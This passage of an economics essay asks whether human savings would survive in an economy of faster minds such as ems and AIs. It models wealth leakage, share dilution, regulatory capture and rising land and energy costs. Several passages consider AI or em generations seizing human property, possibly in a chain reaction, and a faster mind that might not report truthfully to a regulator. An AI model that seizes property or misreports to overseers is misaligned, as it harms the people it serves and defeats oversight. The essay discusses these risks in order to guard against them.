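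These tools could make a small agency much more effective. But a regulator that relied on a faster mind would need to know that the mind was reporting what it found, which is the same problem the bookkeeper has with her manager. The regulator would also have to act on the reports, because better detection does little for savers if the agency brings fewer cases. In an April letter to Atkins published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), a senator wrote that SEC enforcement had fallen by 20 percent, to its lowest level in more than 20 years.

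The firms that a regulator supervises may also shape its rules. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often get the regulation they want, because each firm has far more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a rule change lets ten firms together charge each of 100 million savers an extra $20 a year. Each firm gains $200 million a year, enough to fund a large team of lobbyists. A saver who spent two hours writing to her representative would give up time worth more than the $20 she stood to save.

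The commenter who expects humans to lose their wealth legally points to the enclosure of common land in England, when wealthy landowners used the law to take over land that poorer villagers had depended on. The example shows how a legislature can change what people are entitled to without abandoning property law. Another commenter replied that enclosure probably helped to raise farm output and that living standards later rose for all classes. Those later gains were little help to people who had lost their livelihood, and a retiree similarly couldn't wait a generation for them.

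Businesses already ask for rules that leave them more freedom. The *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026) from FSOC, a council of American financial regulators, reports that participants at a March meeting wanted flexible principles and examiners who encourage innovation. Participants at another meeting in May also asked regulators to avoid overly prescriptive rules, according to FSOC. These requests don't prove regulatory capture, and Atkins reasonably argues that detailed technical rules go out of date. But flexible rules leave more to regulators' judgment, where faster minds would have the greatest advantage over them.

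### Rules that faster minds would want too

One reply to these fears is that faster minds would need orderly markets too. They would trade mostly with one another, so they would want accurate records of who owned what and a way to stop a faulty program from wrecking prices. They could write and update market rules at their own speed, without waiting for a human legislature. Humans who used the same exchange and share register would get much of the benefit without having to make or enforce the rules.

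Traders have made rules for themselves before. Atkins points to the agreement that two dozen New York brokers signed under a buttonwood tree in 1792, which led to the New York Stock Exchange. In under a hundred words, the brokers promised to charge customers at least a quarter of one percent and to give one another preference in their dealings. The agreement protected brokers from competing with one another, at their customers' expense. Fixed commissions lasted on the exchange until 1975.

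Human savers can rely on the faster minds' own rules mainly where both groups face the same risk and a rule can't easily treat them differently.

| Rule | Would faster minds want it for themselves? |
|---|---|
| Accurate share registers | Yes, they own shares too |
| No cheap share issues to insiders | Yes, if they own the same kind of shares |
| Batch auctions | Those that lose races would |
| At least 14 days to answer a share offer | No, 14 days is 38 years to an em |
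| Insurance policies that a human can read | No, they can read long ones |
| Refunds for people who fall for a scam | Only if they fall for scams too |

The rules in the last three rows would need support from human voters or from faster minds that cared about humans. Humans would find it easier to get these rules before faster minds dominated the economy, when legislators still depended mostly on human votes and taxes. Humans would also have to defend the rules afterwards, because a 14-day wait that matters very little to a company today could look like an absurd delay once its managers and most of its owners were ems.

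## How large a loss could human savings survive?

Good rules would reduce the bookkeeper's losses but not end them. Whether she could tolerate the remaining losses depends on how fast they add up and how fast her savings grow.

### A leak in a slow economy

Let r be the yearly return on her savings before any losses, and c the fraction she spends. Let l be the leakage rate, the fraction she loses each year to better-informed traders, manipulated prices, overpriced products, fraud, index changes, cheap share issues and disloyal managers together. Her savings then grow at

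r − c − l.

If all wealth grows at a rate g, her fraction of it changes at

r − c − l − g.

With average values of r, c and l for all biological humans, the second formula gives the change in the human share.

Suppose wealth grows by 2 percent a year after inflation. The bookkeeper earns 7 percent, close to what American shares returned over the twentieth century, and spends 5 percent of her $400,000, or $20,000. Then r − c equals g, so without leakage she would keep pace with the economy. The table shows her position after 35 years.

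| Leakage rate | Her savings | Her fraction of all wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $778,000 | 97% |
| 0.5% | $676,000 | 84% |
| 1% | $568,000 | 70% |
| 2% | $400,000 | 50% |
| 5% | $140,000 | 17% |
| 10% | $24,000 | 3% |

If the investor lost 2 percent a year, she might never notice anything wrong, because her balance would stay the same while her share of all wealth halved. Today's figures for index trades, better-informed traders and fraud suggest that a careful index investor loses between 0.5 and 0.9 percent a year, well below what she could bear.

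The last two rows understate the harm, because the formula assumes that she cuts her spending as her savings shrink. With a 5 percent leak, she would be living on $7,000 a year by the end. If she kept spending $20,000 a year, 2 percent would be the largest leak she could bear indefinitely. She is fifty, so her money would run out when she was 90 with a 3 percent leak, about 76 with a 5 percent leak, and about 66 with a 10 percent leak.

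### The same leak when the economy doubles every month

In Hanson's economy, savings that earned the market return would double every month. The bookkeeper's $400,000 would become $800,000, and she could lose half of that and still have what she started with. If she also withdrew her usual $1,670, she could lose 49.8 percent. The next table leaves out her spending because it makes so little difference at this growth rate.

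| Lost each month | Her savings after a year | Her fraction of all wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.6 billion | 100% |
| 1% | $1.5 billion | 89% |
| 10% | $463 million | 28% |
| 50% | $400,000 | 0.02% |
| 60% | $27,000 | 0.002% |

Losing 10 percent of her savings every month would ruin any investor today, but in this scenario she still ends up very rich because growth is so fast. The amount humans own can hold up even as their share of total wealth collapses.

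The protection lasts only as long as the growth. Forty years of monthly doubling would multiply the economy by a number with 145 digits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth would have to slow down long before the bookkeeper died. But if one year of monthly doubling raised her savings from $400,000 to $1.6 billion, and they then shrank by 10 percent a year, they would take about 80 years to fall back to $400,000.

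Losing half her savings every month in Hanson's economy is equivalent to losing 2 percent a year in the slow one, because in both cases the investor loses half her savings in the time the economy takes to double. Faster growth therefore helps her only if her losses speed up by less. Some losses depend on her own pace, since she sells shares once a month and can answer only so many telephone calls a day. Others, such as the cost of index changes, could speed up as much as the economy does, in which case she would lose as much to them per doubling as she does now.

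She would be worst off if faster minds arrived without the fast growth. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan expects ems to add only a few percentage points to annual growth. If r − c and g were both 5 percent, her savings would shrink whenever she lost more than 5 percent a year.

### Losing share without being cheated

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which compares human investors with landed aristocrats, makes a similar calculation. It divides growth into rounds, called economic generations. If existing owners lose 1 percent of their share to newcomers in each round, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. According to the paper, the true loss is much larger, because existing owners probably capture less than half of the value in today's economy. If they lost half their share in each round, they would have less than 1 percent of it left after seven.

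How quickly the owners' share shrinks depends heavily on what the newcomers take 1 percent of. If they take it only from the growth on the owners' holdings, the owners' wealth grows 1.99 times when the economy doubles. Their share therefore falls by half a percent with each doubling, and takes 138 doublings to halve. That is eleven and a half years in Hanson's economy and more than 2,000 years at today's pace. If newcomers took half of the growth instead, the owners' share would halve within three doublings.

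The newcomers could build up capital without cheating anyone. Suppose humans own all the computers, and three AI agents each want to rent one for a day's work that would earn them $120, $150 and $200. The owners don't know which agent would earn what, so they charge all three the same price. They make the most, $360, by charging $120 each. Two of the agents then have $30 and $80 left over to invest. To leave them with nothing, the owners would have to know what each agent could earn and charge it exactly that. The critic thinks feudal landlords came close to this, because the yield of a field was fairly predictable. Landlords couldn't do the same with factories, because the industrialist knew what a site was worth to him and the landlord didn't.

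Guive Assadi thinks AIs would have good reason to respect human property, but he expects them to end up owning most property. On AXRP, he said this would happen almost whatever humans did, because AIs would earn higher wages than humans and invest them. Suppose that in the slow economy AIs start with nothing and save wages equal to 3 percent of all wealth each year. If everyone's existing holdings grow by 2 percent a year, total wealth grows by 5 percent, so the human share falls by 3 percent a year and halves in 23 years, even without leakage.

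Hanson's ems couldn't save like that, because their wages barely cover the cost of running them. He still forecasts, in a passage of his book that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, that human wealth will grow rapidly but become a small fraction of the total because of "human incompetence, impatience, inattention, and inefficiency". Incompetent investors earn a lower r, and impatient ones have a higher c. If humans spent 5 percent of their savings each year and wealthy faster minds spent 1 percent, that difference alone would halve human wealth relative to theirs in about 17 years.

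Caplan forecasts that humans would keep 100 percent of wealth, because they would own the ems and the ems would own nothing. He expects employers to copy the humblest and most obedient workers. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like that, and asked Caplan to cite research supporting his view. Even if Caplan is right, another human could use a clever em to take all the bookkeeper's savings, and the human share would still be 100 percent.

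A falling share could also worsen a leak that began at 1 percent a year. Once companies no longer needed capital from humans, their managers would have less reason to treat human owners fairly, and humans would have less to spend on lobbying for the rules that protect them.

### Losing everything at once

Growth can make up for a leak because some money is always left to grow, but it can't restore savings that have fallen to zero. A 0.5 percent chance each year of losing everything costs the same on average as a leak of 0.5 percent a year. But after 35 years, the leak would leave the bookkeeper with 16 percent less than she could have had, while the yearly risk would give her a 16 percent chance of having nothing.

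Small risks add up quickly if they recur at the pace of faster minds. Caplan made this point about outright seizure on Econlib (2016). If each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of taking all human property, he argued, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. Humans get through one generation with a probability of 0.995, so the chance that they lose everything within n generations is

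1 − 0.995ⁿ.

For the risk to reach 40 percent, n has to be about 100. At 1,000 times human speed, that means a new generation every ten years of em experience, which is short for a generation. Longer generations would lower the risk.

| Length of an em generation | Generations per human year | Chance of losing everything in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% |
| 25 years | 40 | 18% |
| 100 years | 10 | 5% |

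Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", with few guarantees. Caplan wasn't satisfied, and asked in another Econlib post whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why.

It could be wrong because the risk in each generation may not be independent of the others. The 0.5 percent might express doubt about whether ems are the kind of minds that would rob humans at all. In that case, if they aren't, the hundredth generation will be as harmless as the first, so the total risk stays at 0.5 percent however many generations pass. Caplan thought the risk was more likely to rise. In a short assessment on Econlib, he wrote that human-like ems would develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations, making conflict more likely.

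Property law rules out seizure, but the same arithmetic applies to whoever manages the bookkeeper's savings. Suppose her fund replaces its managers each time they have experienced ten years, and each new team has a 0.5 percent chance of ruining the fund. The fund would go through 100 teams in a calendar year, giving her a 39 percent chance of losing everything in that time.

She could divide her money among ten such funds. If they failed independently, the chance of all ten failing in the same year would be about 1 in 11,000. She would still lose 39 percent of her money in an average year, because spreading it doesn't make any of the funds safer. It replaces a large risk of ruin with a steady loss, which she can withstand if her savings grow faster than she loses them. In an economy that doubled every month, she would hardly notice losing 39 percent a year. In the slow economy, half her savings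 would be gone within a year and a half.

She would also have to divide her remaining savings among new funds after each failure. Each of the original ten funds would have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving ten years, so she would probably lose all ten if she did nothing.

None of this helps if the funds fail together. Suppose all ten rely on the same AI model, and a tenth of the risk comes from flaws in it that would ruin every fund at once. This shared risk is about 5 percent a year, and adding more funds that use the same model wouldn't reduce it. One failure might also set off others. In his AXRP interview with Assadi, Daniel Filan suggested that even if each AI had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the first to do it could start a chain reaction. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another to protect the property system. Funds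 can also bring one another down without any wrongdoing, because a failing fund may have to sell its assets quickly, which lowers the value of other funds that hold the same assets.

### What the money has to buy

The bookkeeper's $400,000 would pay for 20 years of her present life, even if it earned nothing. If her living costs doubled, it would pay for ten, although her statement would show the same balance. Let p be the rate at which her living costs rise. What her savings can buy then changes at

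r − c − l − p.

If the prices of the things she needs stay the same, p is zero and only the amount she owns matters. If those prices rise as fast as total wealth grows, p equals g and the formula becomes the one for her share of all wealth. A collapse in the human share of wealth would then hurt her as much as losing the money.

The prices of different goods might move in very different directions. A reader of Caplan's critique on Econlib imagined a world in 2116 where income per human buys about eight times as many basic diets as today, and a robot butler costs about as much as a washing machine. An official inflation figure would average such prices together. If ems did most of the buying, it would mainly follow the price of computers and cooling, and would be a poor guide to the price of bread.

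Land and energy are the most likely to rise in price, because faster minds need them too and nobody can make more land. Suppose half of the bookkeeper's $20,000 goes on rent and energy, and their prices double every month, as Hanson's economy does. If she lost half her savings each month, growth would make up the loss and she would still have $400,000 after five months. But her living costs would have risen to $330,000 a year, so she couldn't live on her savings even though she had kept them.

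Bostrom's poor rentiers have the same problem, because they bid against a vast number of other minds for energy. *Superintelligence 18* quotes his description of a world where anti-aging medicine and virtual reality exist, but most humans may be unable to afford them. According to *Superintelligence 17*, this outcome is avoidable if new minds must get their resources from their parents instead of a common pool. A commenter there pointed out that expanding into space would only postpone the shortage, because the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow it.

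Before resources run short, even a tiny share of a very large economy could support everyone. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a hypothetical case in which American billionaires give 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. In Hanson's economy, that would take 16 months. But the essay measures wealth by what it can buy for human needs, so if land and food became more expensive, the billionaires' wealth in money terms would have to double more than 16 times.

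The bookkeeper could protect herself against rising land and energy prices by owning her house, the land under it and solar panels on the roof. Rising prices would then make her richer, but taxes could still force her out. One commenter expects that AIs with no concern for humans would vote for land taxes that humans couldn't pay. Even an ordinary tax could become too much for her. A 1 percent tax on a $200,000 plot is $2,000 a year, but after the price had doubled five times she would owe $64,000 a year, more than three times what she lives on. She could sell the plot for $6.4 million, but she would need to find somewhere cheaper to live. In Hanson's scenario she probably could, well away from the em cities.
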